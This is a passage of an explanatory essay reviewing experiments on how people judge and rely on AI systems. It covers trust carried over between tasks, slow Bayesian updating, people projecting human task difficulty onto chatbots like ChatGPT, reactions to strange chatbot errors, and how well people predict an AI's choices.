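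A more serious weakness is that the AI always scored 90% on pictures and 30% on grammar. Perhaps watching an AI answer questions about pictures impresses people no matter how many it gets right. Biswas and colleagues could have checked this by giving half the participants an assistant that was good at grammar and bad at pictures.

### Slow learning

A 60-point difference in accuracy led to a difference of only 5 points on the next task, partly because people barely changed their minds about the first task. Together, the coefficients in the appendices imply that 10 extra points of accuracy raised the final estimate on the same task by only about 2 points. This is a rough inference from several analyses, but it fits the experiment's second main finding, that people learned from the AI's answers at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

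Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine an existing belief with new evidence. How far a belief should move depends on how firmly the person holds it, so Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. From the replies, the researchers worked out how many past answers each starting belief was worth. Suppose someone expects 60% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After one correct answer, the new estimate should be

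(9 × 0.60 + 1) / 10 = 0.64

Bayes' rule therefore prescribes a rise of 4 points, but a typical participant would have moved by about 2. Many people's replies to the imaginary questions were inconsistent, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates from the 7,200 trials. Participants updated at 52% of the Bayesian rate in that analysis and at 47% to 49% in more lenient ones.

Because people update slowly, they form less of an opinion on one task to carry to the next, but any mistaken expectation also lasts longer. Suppose someone starts the grammar task expecting 80% accuracy, again held as firmly as if it were based on nine past answers. The AI then gets three of ten right. By Bayes' rule the estimate should fall to 54%, but someone who moved half as far each time would still expect 67%.

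Trust also predicted reliance in this experiment. When a person's estimate of the AI was 80 rather than 50, the odds that they let it answer were about 1.7 times as high. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often. If trust affects reliance causally, a carry-over of 5 points would move someone who lets the AI answer half the time to only about 52%.

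### How much should a rational user carry over?

Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with a rational user who carries nothing over from one task to the next. That standard is right only if success on one task gives no information about success on the other.

Suppose that the AI systems a user might meet average 60% accuracy on each of two tasks, that accuracy is equally spread out on both, and that the correlation between the tasks is *r*. The user learns that this particular system gets 90% on the first task. The best guess for the second is then

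60 + 30*r*

This comes to 60% if *r* is 0, 69% if it is 0.3 and 87% if it is 0.9. Someone who carried over 3 points in every 10 would guess 69%, which is 9 points too high if *r* is 0, correct if it is 0.3 and 18 points too low if it is 0.9. Carry-over is an error only where it exceeds the real correlation, just as illusory halo is only the part of the correlation between a supervisor's ratings that exceeds the real one.

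Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the correlation between performance in mathematics and in vision was .87. Among the best nine, it was .73. Judged by these correlations, people who know nothing about an AI system may carry over too little of their opinion from the first task to the next. People who already know that the system is one of the best learn less from its success on the first task, so they should carry over less.

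In the experiment itself, the right amount of carryover from one task to the next was below zero. Each participant met all three accuracy levels once, so after a task at 90%, the next had to be at 30% or 60%, an average of 45%. This corresponds to a correlation of −0.5 in the formula. Participants could hardly have guessed this, and it would be harsh to call them irrational for expecting a good assistant to stay good. The experiment shows that people carry their opinion of an AI from one task to the next, but it doesn't show that doing so is a mistake.

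The formula also assumes that the user knows the first accuracy exactly. A user who has seen nine right answers out of ten has only a rough estimate of it, so the best guess should be somewhat closer to 60%.

Differences between tasks matter more. Suppose a typical chatbot gets 88% of letters right but only 50% of meter readings, and chatbots' scores vary by the same amount on both tasks. A chatbot that gets 90% of letters right is only 2 points better than usual, so the best guess for its meter readings is 50 + 2*r*, or at most 52%, where *r* is the correlation between scores on the two tasks.

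Biswas and colleagues' participants had little idea how well the AI usually did on each kind of task. Among people who ended the previous task with the same opinion of the AI, average starting estimates for grammar, travel and pictures were within 3 points of one another, although the AI's accuracy on these tasks turned out to be 30%, 60% and 90%.

### When people have seen the record on both tasks

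People have less reason to carry over their opinion of an AI once they have direct evidence about the second task. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested a principle from decision theory called choice independence. It holds that if you would give task A to an AI that is good at both A and B, you should also give it to one that is equally good at A but bad at B. The principle applies only if performance on B provides no information about performance on A.

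In the experiment, 611 people played farmers who had to predict how much water two invented crops needed, using three numbers about the growing conditions. They received a rule of thumb for the easy crop, which made them fairly accurate, but had to work out a rule for the hard one from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. For some people, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, while for others it made systematic errors on one of them.

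When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people used it less for the easy crop, even though its predictions there were still the best possible. This is a horn effect in reliance as well as in stated trust. But when the AI made errors on the easy crop, people could become more willing to use it for the hard one, the opposite of a horn effect. Perhaps its success on the hard crop stood out more against its failure on the easy one, or people liked a clear division of labour.

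Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) note in *Mind the Gap!* that these participants had seen separate graphs of the AI's errors on each crop. Someone without those graphs might reasonably expect an AI that misjudges one crop to misjudge another, but these participants had little to learn about the AI's performance on the easy crop from its performance on the hard one. The drop in use therefore looks more like a real error than the carry-over to an unfamiliar task does. It also resembles the strong form of the halo effect, because people had evidence about the easy crop itself.

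*Mind the Gap!* tests the same idea with professional writing. Thirty-two bilingual people in writing-related jobs used an AI assistant to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with half starting in each language. The assistant used a small version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that was better at following instructions and writing persuasively in English than in Spanish. Writers who started in Spanish used the assistant less in English than those who started in English. There was moderate evidence that starting in English increased use in Spanish.

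This is weak evidence because there were only 16 writers in each order. Practice could also explain the main result, since people may need less help with their second advertisement. Practice wouldn't explain why those who started in English may have used the assistant more the second time, but that finding is less certain. One of the two measures was also indirect: it recorded the share of tool use that went to drafting new text, which can fall when someone switches to the assistant's other tools. In a second experiment, the differences in use had no effect on how much readers donated.

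Biswas and colleagues also describe a study by Pareek and colleagues in which people classified familiar and unfamiliar things with an AI's help. Their trust in the AI on the unfamiliar things depended on how well it had done on the familiar ones. Carry-over may be the best people can do here, because someone who can't tell whether an AI has identified a rare plant correctly can at least check how it does with a daisy.

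### What people conclude from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed people how the model had answered a different question and asked them to estimate again for the first question. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. The model was unnamed, so its reputation couldn't influence people's estimates.

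In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and showed people more pairs of that kind. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to predict whether people would change their beliefs on 10,000 new random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance of a change was .46 when the model had answered the earlier question wrongly and .32 when it had answered correctly. Both numbers are probably too high for random pairs, because the researchers had filled BERT's training data with pairs that changed people's beliefs. The gap between the numbers is more informative, and it suggests that people generalize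 more readily from a model's errors than from its successes.

The researchers also asked whether such beliefs lead people to use AI for the wrong tasks. They imagined one model that can do only arithmetic and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, while a user of the first model sensibly keeps to arithmetic.

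Suppose each user has 100 questions of each kind. The first model answers 100 questions, all correctly, and the second answers 300 and gets 100 wrong. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the two models are equally useful, because the second model's 100 extra correct answers cancel out its 100 errors. If errors do more harm than that, the user is better off with the first, weaker model.

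Vafa and colleagues built the cost of errors into a score for each model. Let *b* be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer a question correctly. Then

- if the model answers correctly, the score is *b*;
- if it answers wrongly, the score is α × (1 − *b*).

The weight α is the harm of trusting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of trusting a correct one. It also determines how sure someone should be before using the model. Using the model is worthwhile when *b* is at least α × (1 − *b*), or equivalently, when *b* is at least α / (1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 9 gives 90% and 99 gives 99%. The researchers then divided the total by the highest possible score, so the result runs from 0 to 1. Here are four of the eight models they compared, all since overtaken by newer ones.

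| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | .466 | .397 | .393 | .392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | .512 | .393 | .384 | .381 |
| GPT-3.5 | .528 | .397 | .386 | .382 |
| GPT-4 | .569 | .408 | .386 | .379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. A plausible reason is that a better model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second, even when the model gets it wrong.

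But the evidence for that conclusion is thin. GPT-4 led by .041 at the 50% threshold, but at 99% the best and worst models were only .013 apart. At 99%, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, so a strong model would have had relatively few wrong answers to count. The table of scores also has no margins of error.

At the 99% threshold, the score also penalises extra confidence that would rarely change what a person did. The score there is roughly the average of 1 − *b* over a model's wrong answers. A score of .379 means that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and .392 means that they gave Alpaca about 61%. Someone who insists on 99% certainty wouldn't use either model at those levels of confidence.

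These beliefs were also BERT's predictions, since no one had judged most of the pairs the researchers used to compare the models. BERT predicted what people in general would believe after a single answer from the AI, but real users differ from one another and see many answers. The survey is good evidence about how people react to one answer, but the ranking of models at high thresholds is much less certain.

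### Evidence of more selective trust

Regular users of an AI seem to trust it more for some tasks than for others. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students, about two-thirds of them in computer science. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' trust in ChatGPT averaged 3.05 for summarising, 3.01 for coding, 2.52 for problem-solving and 2.19 for finding sources.

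Overall trust in ChatGPT also poorly predicted trust in particular tasks. It correlated .09 with trust in its coding and −.04 with trust in its summaries. The highest of the 11 correlations, for finding sources, was .31, well below the .51 that Thorndike found between one officer's ratings of intelligence and physique. Single ratings are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but a powerful general impression should still have produced higher ones.

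Bouyzourn and Birch see the .31 as a sign of over-reliance, because ChatGPT was known for inventing references. But the students trusted it less with sources than with any other task, so as a group they seem to have known about the problem. One of the four students the researchers interviewed discovered it when he looked up references that did not exist. He then stopped trusting ChatGPT "for more complex situations", a wider conclusion than the missing references supported.

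The survey can't show what caused these opinions. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on whether an AI that appears to do more things also seems better at them. They showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. For some people the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also labelled the topic and checked the facts.

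The extra functions clearly made the assistant seem more versatile, with a standardised effect of .40. The effects on how intelligent it seemed (.13) and on trust in its ability (.11) were much smaller, and neither was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Both estimates were positive, so a small halo effect is still possible.

The correlations in the same data are much stronger. People who found the assistant more versatile also tended to find it more intelligent (.60), and those who found it more intelligent tended to trust its ability more (.65). A researcher who saw only these correlations might have concluded that extra functions create a large halo.

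Mao and colleagues varied the number of things the assistant did, not how well it did them, as the halo design does. Participants saw one short display, had little chance to test the assistant and never had to rely on it. The experiment therefore shows that a longer list of features does little to increase trust, but an impressive performance could still increase it more.

### Similar tasks and direct evidence

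An older experiment with robots helps explain why carry-over is sometimes large and sometimes absent. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied 32 people who watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The household robot had two kinds of task, picking up objects and finding its way around a room. Participants saw a machine either succeed or fail at two tasks of the same kind. Before and after watching, they rated how much they trusted it to do three other tasks.

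People's trust changed most for the kind of task they had just watched, but it also changed somewhat for the other kind. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the machine to do a new task differed from their trust in it to do the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale when the new task was of the same kind, and 1.78 points when it was of the other kind. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the machine correlated above .9 with trust in it for tasks of the same kind and difficulty, but only .5 to .6 for tasks of a different kind.

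Soh and colleagues turned this pattern into a mathematical model that places tasks on a map, with similar tasks close together. When a machine succeeds or fails at one task, trust changes most at nearby points on the map. The model calculates the similarity of two tasks from the distance *d* between them:

similarity = exp(−*d*²)

The similarity is 1 for identical tasks, .78 at a distance of 0.5, .37 at a distance of 1 and .02 at a distance of 2. It corresponds to *r* in the formula 60 + 30*r*, except that each pair of tasks has its own value. This model and two related ones predicted people's trust in new tasks better than models that gave each person a single level of trust. The experiment had 32 participants and measured only stated trust, so it can't show how people form these judgements, but the idea fits most of the other results.

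In Vafa and colleagues' survey, most random pairs were probably far apart on such a map. For example, BERT predicted that a correct answer about a television comedy would leave people's expectations about arithmetic unchanged. The amount of evidence matters too. By the earlier calculation, one correct answer might raise a typical person's estimate by 2 points on the same task. If 30% of that carries over, their estimate for the next task rises by only 0.6 of a point, which few people would report. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw ten answers before moving to the next task, so they had more to carry over.

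The Edinburgh students had used ChatGPT for many of the tasks they rated, which should outweigh anything they inferred from other tasks. Mao and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had seen little evidence of how good the assistant was at anything. The two-crop result fits this explanation worst, because people had evidence about both tasks, yet the AI's errors on the hard crop still put them off using it for the easy one.

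Judging an AI by its performance on similar tasks is sensible, but it works only if tasks that seem similar to people are also similar for the AI. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 correctly worked out where one footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could do the same for another player on the same team, but Llama-2 answered incorrectly for that player.

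## Do people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard?

People expect AI to struggle with what humans find hard, though less strongly than they expect this of other people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) asked about 900 people to predict how ChatGPT had answered school mathematics problems. People were most confident that ChatGPT had correctly answered the problems humans find easy, but it had done about as well on the hard ones.

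Human projection is the assumption that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. A task's human difficulty is the share of people who fail it, and someone who projects uses that share to predict what the AI will fail. Projection also affects how much a single result changes a person's opinion of the AI. The tenant might shrug if the chatbot got a compound interest calculation wrong, but stop using it if it got 7 + 5 wrong.

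### One ability and one difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with how people judge one another. In their model, everyone has a single ability and every task has a single difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind to score standardised tests, often with a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

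Suppose a new colleague's ability is either 2 or 0, and you think the two are equally likely. You can watch the colleague try an easy task, with a difficulty of −2, or a hard one, with a difficulty of 2. The formula gives these chances of success:

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| High ability (2) | 98% | 50% |
| Low ability (0) | 88% | 12% |

If the colleague fails the easy task, you should think much less of them, because able people fail it only 1.8% of the time and less able people 11.9% of the time. The chance that the colleague has high ability falls from 50% to

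1.8 / (1.8 + 11.9) = 13%

Failing the hard task counts less against a person because half of able people fail it too, so the chance of high ability falls only to 36%. Passing the hard task raises that chance to 81%, while passing the easy task raises it only to 53% because nearly everyone passes.

These are sensible conclusions about a person. To apply the same reasoning to an AI, you need to know how hard each task is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix what they know about this with human difficulty:

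perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The weight λ runs from 0, where a person knows exactly how hard each task is for the AI, to 1, where they rely entirely on how hard it is for humans. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if people start by guessing that a task is as hard for an AI as for a human, then adjust that guess using a rough impression of the AI. The less reliable the impression, the larger λ should be. If the impression's typical error is twice that of the starting guess, λ is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Some projection is therefore reasonable for someone who knows little about AI.

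Suppose that both tasks are equally hard for the AI, with a difficulty of 0 for each, so its failures are unrelated to how hard humans find the tasks. This table shows the probability a user would assign to the AI having high ability, depending on how much the user projects.

| What the user sees | Full projection (λ = 1) | Half projection (λ = 0.5) | No projection (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails the easy task | 13% | 15% | 19% |
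| AI fails the hard task | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| AI passes the easy task | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| AI passes the hard task | 81% | 73% | 64% |

The last column is correct for this AI, because a success or failure means the same on either task. A user who projects fully is 17 points too optimistic after watching the AI try the hard task, whether it passes or fails. After the easy task, the same user is 6 to 11 points too pessimistic. This gives sellers a reason to demonstrate products on tasks that look difficult, since buyers will be impressed by a success and forgive a failure.

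### School mathematics

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured how hard each problem was for humans by having an average of about 41 adults answer it. The share of people who answered wrong ranged from zero on the easiest problems to more than 90% on the hardest.

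The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems at each level of difficulty, as measured by how hard people found them. These figures are out of date, since today's best models rarely get simple mathematics wrong and make most of their elementary errors in vision.

In the belief experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each of ten problems right, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants also solved the problems themselves and could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions did not mention how hard people find the problems. The results below are approximate.

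| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Change per 10 points of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person, expected | 85% | 30% | −6.5 |
| Random person, actual | 95% | 21% | −10 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, expected | 90% | 65% | −3.2 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, actual | 80% | 80% | −1 or less |

For each percentage point harder a problem was for humans, people's confidence in another person fell by 0.65 points and their confidence in ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points. The actual decline in ChatGPT's performance was too small to distinguish from zero, so people over-trusted it on easy problems and under-trusted it on hard ones. They made the opposite error about other people, whose performance fell more with difficulty than expected.

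λ was not necessarily one half, even though the slope for ChatGPT was half the slope for people. Participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics, giving it an average of 80% against 64% for a person. This could also flatten the slope, because someone of high ability has less trouble with moderately hard problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked at only the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, confidence in people fell by 0.35 points, close to the figure for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have projected almost fully while thinking of ChatGPT as a very good mathematician.

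The design may have exaggerated the effect, because participants had to solve each problem just before judging it, which left its difficulty fresh in their minds. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot without trying it may have a weaker sense of how hard it is, and so project less of that difficulty onto the AI.

Participants' estimates of how well people would do on each problem explained 39% of the variation in people's results, while their estimates for ChatGPT explained 0.2% of the variation in its results. Part of this gap arises because the human result for each problem averages many answers, while ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer. Even so, participants' estimates barely helped predict which problems ChatGPT would get wrong.

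People's beliefs about ChatGPT would have been more accurate about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave Bard the same problems, its accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, almost exactly the decline people expected of ChatGPT. GPT-4 started near 98% on the easiest problems and declined by about 1 point. Few users in 2023 could have known which chatbots had trouble with the problems people found hard.

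Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error, even though it leads to mistakes. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid those mistakes, but might need far more experience before knowing when to use the AI. Projection is a shortcut that works when human difficulty predicts AI difficulty. On the simple questions that Kelly and colleagues used in 2026, the relationship was closer to the reverse, so a user who projected would have done worse than one who ignored human difficulty.

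### After one success or failure

In another part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, either easy or hard, and estimated its chance on the first problem again. Other participants did the same for a person.

The results fit the ability model. A success raised people's estimates more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The hard problems that ChatGPT solved were about 80 points harder than the easy ones it solved, and according to the regression, this difference added about 13 points to the rise in people's estimates. The easy problems that it failed were about 68 points easier than the hard ones it failed, which added about 5 points to the fall. For a person, the corresponding figures were 16 and 11 points.

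Similarity between problems could also explain the result for successes. Participants always judged a hard problem, so ChatGPT's success on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant simply because the two problems were similar. In the robot experiment by Soh and colleagues, trust also transferred most readily between similar tasks.

But if people cared only about similarity, seeing ChatGPT fail another hard problem should have worried them more than seeing it fail an easy one. It worried them less, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The effect was smaller for failures than for successes, which could mean that people consider both difficulty and similarity, and that after a failure similarity partly cancels out the effect of difficulty.

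### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing use

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out what happens when someone keeps projecting while using an AI for a long time. A manager might have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. If people get 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 66% of each, the manager should give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI.

Suppose a manager projects human difficulty fully onto AI, and the AI starts with only the hard tasks and does them far better than people do. The manager infers that the AI has more ability than people, so it must be better at the easy tasks too. The manager then hands those over as well.

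The AI now gets 66% right on both easy and hard tasks. No single level of ability can produce this pattern, so the manager settles on the level that fits best. With the logistic curve, this is the level whose two expected success rates add up to the observed total, 66 + 66 = 132. Those expected rates are about 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. The total for people is only 78 + 23 = 101, so the manager still judges the AI more able and keeps it on both jobs.

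If the AI's total were below 101, the manager would not use it for either easy or hard tasks. An AI that got 20% of easy tasks and 70% of hard tasks right would go unused, although it would triple the success rate on hard tasks. A manager who had never tried the AI could also keep a low opinion of it, because nothing would happen to change that opinion. As AI improves, such managers start using it too late and then use it for too much.

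One mistake lowers accuracy more than the other. With ten tasks of each kind, the best arrangement in the first example leads to 14.4 correct results on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI does every task and 10.1 if people do.

This argument's weakest assumption is that the manager never questions the idea of a single ability. The manager expects the AI to get 90% of easy tasks right, but month after month it gets 66%. Anyone who kept separate records for easy and hard tasks would notice the gap, and could work out the best arrangement without any theory of what AI finds hard.

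### Morgan and the black box

The delegation experiment used the same success rates as this example. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half easy for people and half hard, with a coloured border showing which kind each was. For each problem, they chose either a random person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who would do ten more problems of each kind.

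One group used "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used an AI with the same success rates, but the instructions called it a "black box" and never compared it to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to discourage projection, so fewer people would give it every task.

In the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages represent about 20 people and 9. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best arrangement, as did 73% of the black-box group. According to the model, people who project fully should not settle on that arrangement, so most participants can't have been projecting fully, even in the Morgan group.

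In an earlier sample, with groups of 150 and 159 people, those who saw the black box also over-adopted less, but they were no more likely to choose the best arrangement. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which kind of problem was harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second, smaller sample. The less humanlike AI reduced over-adoption in both samples, but it led to better decisions only in the smaller one.

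It is less clear that projection was the cause. After the 60 problems, participants estimated how often the AI and people succeeded.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI, estimate by the Morgan group | 71% | 70% |
| AI, estimate by the black-box group | 61% | 65% |
| AI, actual | 66% | 66% |
| People, estimate by the Morgan group | 72% | 48% |
| People, estimate by the black-box group | 69% | 42% |
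| People, actual | 78% | 23% |

By this point, neither group on average expected the AI to do much worse on hard problems. The Morgan group rated the AI and people almost equally on easy problems, so it isn't surprising that some of its members chose the AI for both easy and hard problems. The black-box group thought people were clearly better at the easy problems, mainly because it rated the AI lower. That lower rating could explain much of the difference in over-adoption without any projection.

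The black-box group had also started with lower expectations of the AI, but when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for these, the difference in over-adoption remained about the same size. Opinions of the AI on easy and hard problems were also more closely linked in the Morgan group. In the larger sample, people who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy problems at the end rated it 2.6 points higher on hard ones. For the black box, the figure was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to think in terms of general ability, which is close to a halo effect. This link is better evidence for the theory than the adoption figures.

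### Mistakes that no person would make

People can also assume that an AI shares their sense of which questions are similar. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website that the economist Emily Oster founded. Dewey compares a parent's question with a collection of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. The website's staff have checked the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about a different question.

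Some of these failures are easier to understand than others. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person who was half listening might give it. An answer about brands of baby food is equally unhelpful and much stranger.

The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question in two different ways. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to misunderstand in one way than in the other. In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half of them saw useless answers of the reasonable kind, and the other half saw the strange kind.

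Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. After the reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after the strange ones. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange errors, and trust fell 75% further. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of those who had seen reasonable errors used the chatbot, compared with 1.3% of those who had seen strange ones. These were only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

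Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Here both groups saw two errors, so the difference between them came from the kind of error. Since both groups judged the same chatbot, at least one must have misjudged it. Parents who rated Dewey's answers found most of them very useful, which suggests that the people who saw strange errors were put off more than they should have been.

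Still, the experiment doesn't establish that people reacted this way because they treated Dewey like a person. No group saw a human adviser make the same mistakes. Someone who knew how Dewey worked might also see confusing car seats with baby food as a sign of poor matching. And the experiment measured strangeness by how strange the mistakes seemed to parents, so it can't separate projection from a dislike of irrelevant answers.

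### A contrary result

If people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard, errors on easy tasks should put them off an AI more than errors on hard ones. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a classification program was less accurate when it made errors on cases described as easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues later tested the same idea with real money in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) and found no clear effect on what people would pay.

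The 577 participants, all American adults, watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The diagrams were boxes joined by arrows, and ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a fork or other complication. The researchers arranged for the tool to get one, three or five of the ten wrong. For some participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex.

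Participants then had to write their own instructions for the tool to draw new diagrams, and would earn 50 cents for each one it drew correctly. Before each attempt, they bid the most they would pay to use the tool. The computer picked a random price, and if the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid it and used the tool. With this method, people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth. Someone who expects a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents if they don't mind the risk.

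Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, but the drop was smaller than the tool's record would justify. The middle column below shows what a participant would bid if they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Bid that matches the record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

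People may have bid low out of caution, or because they doubted they could write good instructions. But when the AI's record showed five errors instead of one, bids fell by only 6 cents, although a drop of 20 cents was justified. Biswas and colleagues also found that people learned too little from an AI's results.

The kind of diagram made little difference. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents. The estimated difference rounds to 1 cent (standard error about 1 cent, p = .161). It was 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after several, although Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that it would grow with more errors.

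A secondary measure did differ. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task, and their ratings changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones, by 0.09 points (p = .036). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. The statements were also about AI in general, whereas the bids concerned this tool.

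In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but people who followed AI more closely did not. Perhaps people who know less about AI need to rely more on how hard a task is for humans, as the formula for λ would suggest. The researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made, but the result still needs a separate test.

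### Expected and clear patterns

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing expected patterns of errors from clear ones. A pattern is expected if it matches what the user already believed, for example that complex diagrams are harder, and clear if the user can see it and predict the next error. Calculators have very different abilities from people, since they can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation, yet everyone knows what they are good for.

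Both error patterns in this experiment were easy to see because the tool worked through the diagrams either from simplest to most complex or in the opposite order, so its errors were grouped at one end. Participants could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams, even though this was unexpected. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing whether the clarity of the pattern matters by making the errors random or linking them to something people are unlikely to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. If clarity matters, people should then rely on the tool less, even if it makes the same number of errors.

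Averaging the bids may also have hidden some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and someone who saw the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Since the new diagrams included both kinds, these two people could have the same average bid even if each had learned exactly where the tool was weak. Researchers would have to compare bids for simple and complex diagrams separately to see whether this happened.

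The result conflicts less with Dreyfuss and Raux than it first seems to. In their experiment, people's estimates of ChatGPT fell about 5 percentage points more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, a 5-point difference is worth 2.5 cents. The margin of error in the diagram experiment runs from roughly −1 to +3 cents, which includes both 2.5 cents and zero. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, or 10 percentage points.

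On the other hand, most of their participants saw three or five errors, whereas those judging ChatGPT saw one. If each easy error did extra damage, the difference should have been larger and easier to detect with more errors. Together, the two experiments make a large effect on reliance unlikely, at least when people can see the pattern of errors, but a small effect is still possible.

### Predicting what an AI would choose

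People also use human behaviour as a guide to what AI will do when a question has no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people made choices about money, such as how much to risk on a bet or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI, GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

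When people had 100 tokens to share with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average. They predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems that people had answered themselves, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the AI's.

Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Generous people also expected more generosity from the AI in a problem they hadn't answered themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

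In September 2025, He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict the choices of other participants. The link between people's own choices and their predictions was about as strong as when people predicted the AI's choices, but the predictions were much more accurate on average. Experience with AI didn't seem to help, since participants in the first experiment who used generative AI more often were no better at predicting its choices.

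## Why do fluent and confident answers pass for competent ones?

Fluent and confident answers pass for competent ones because people who speak well about a subject usually know something about it. A language model can write just as well when its answer is wrong, so its fluency is a much weaker sign of accuracy. In the main experiment on this question, people who read a model's explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

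### How much fluency reveals
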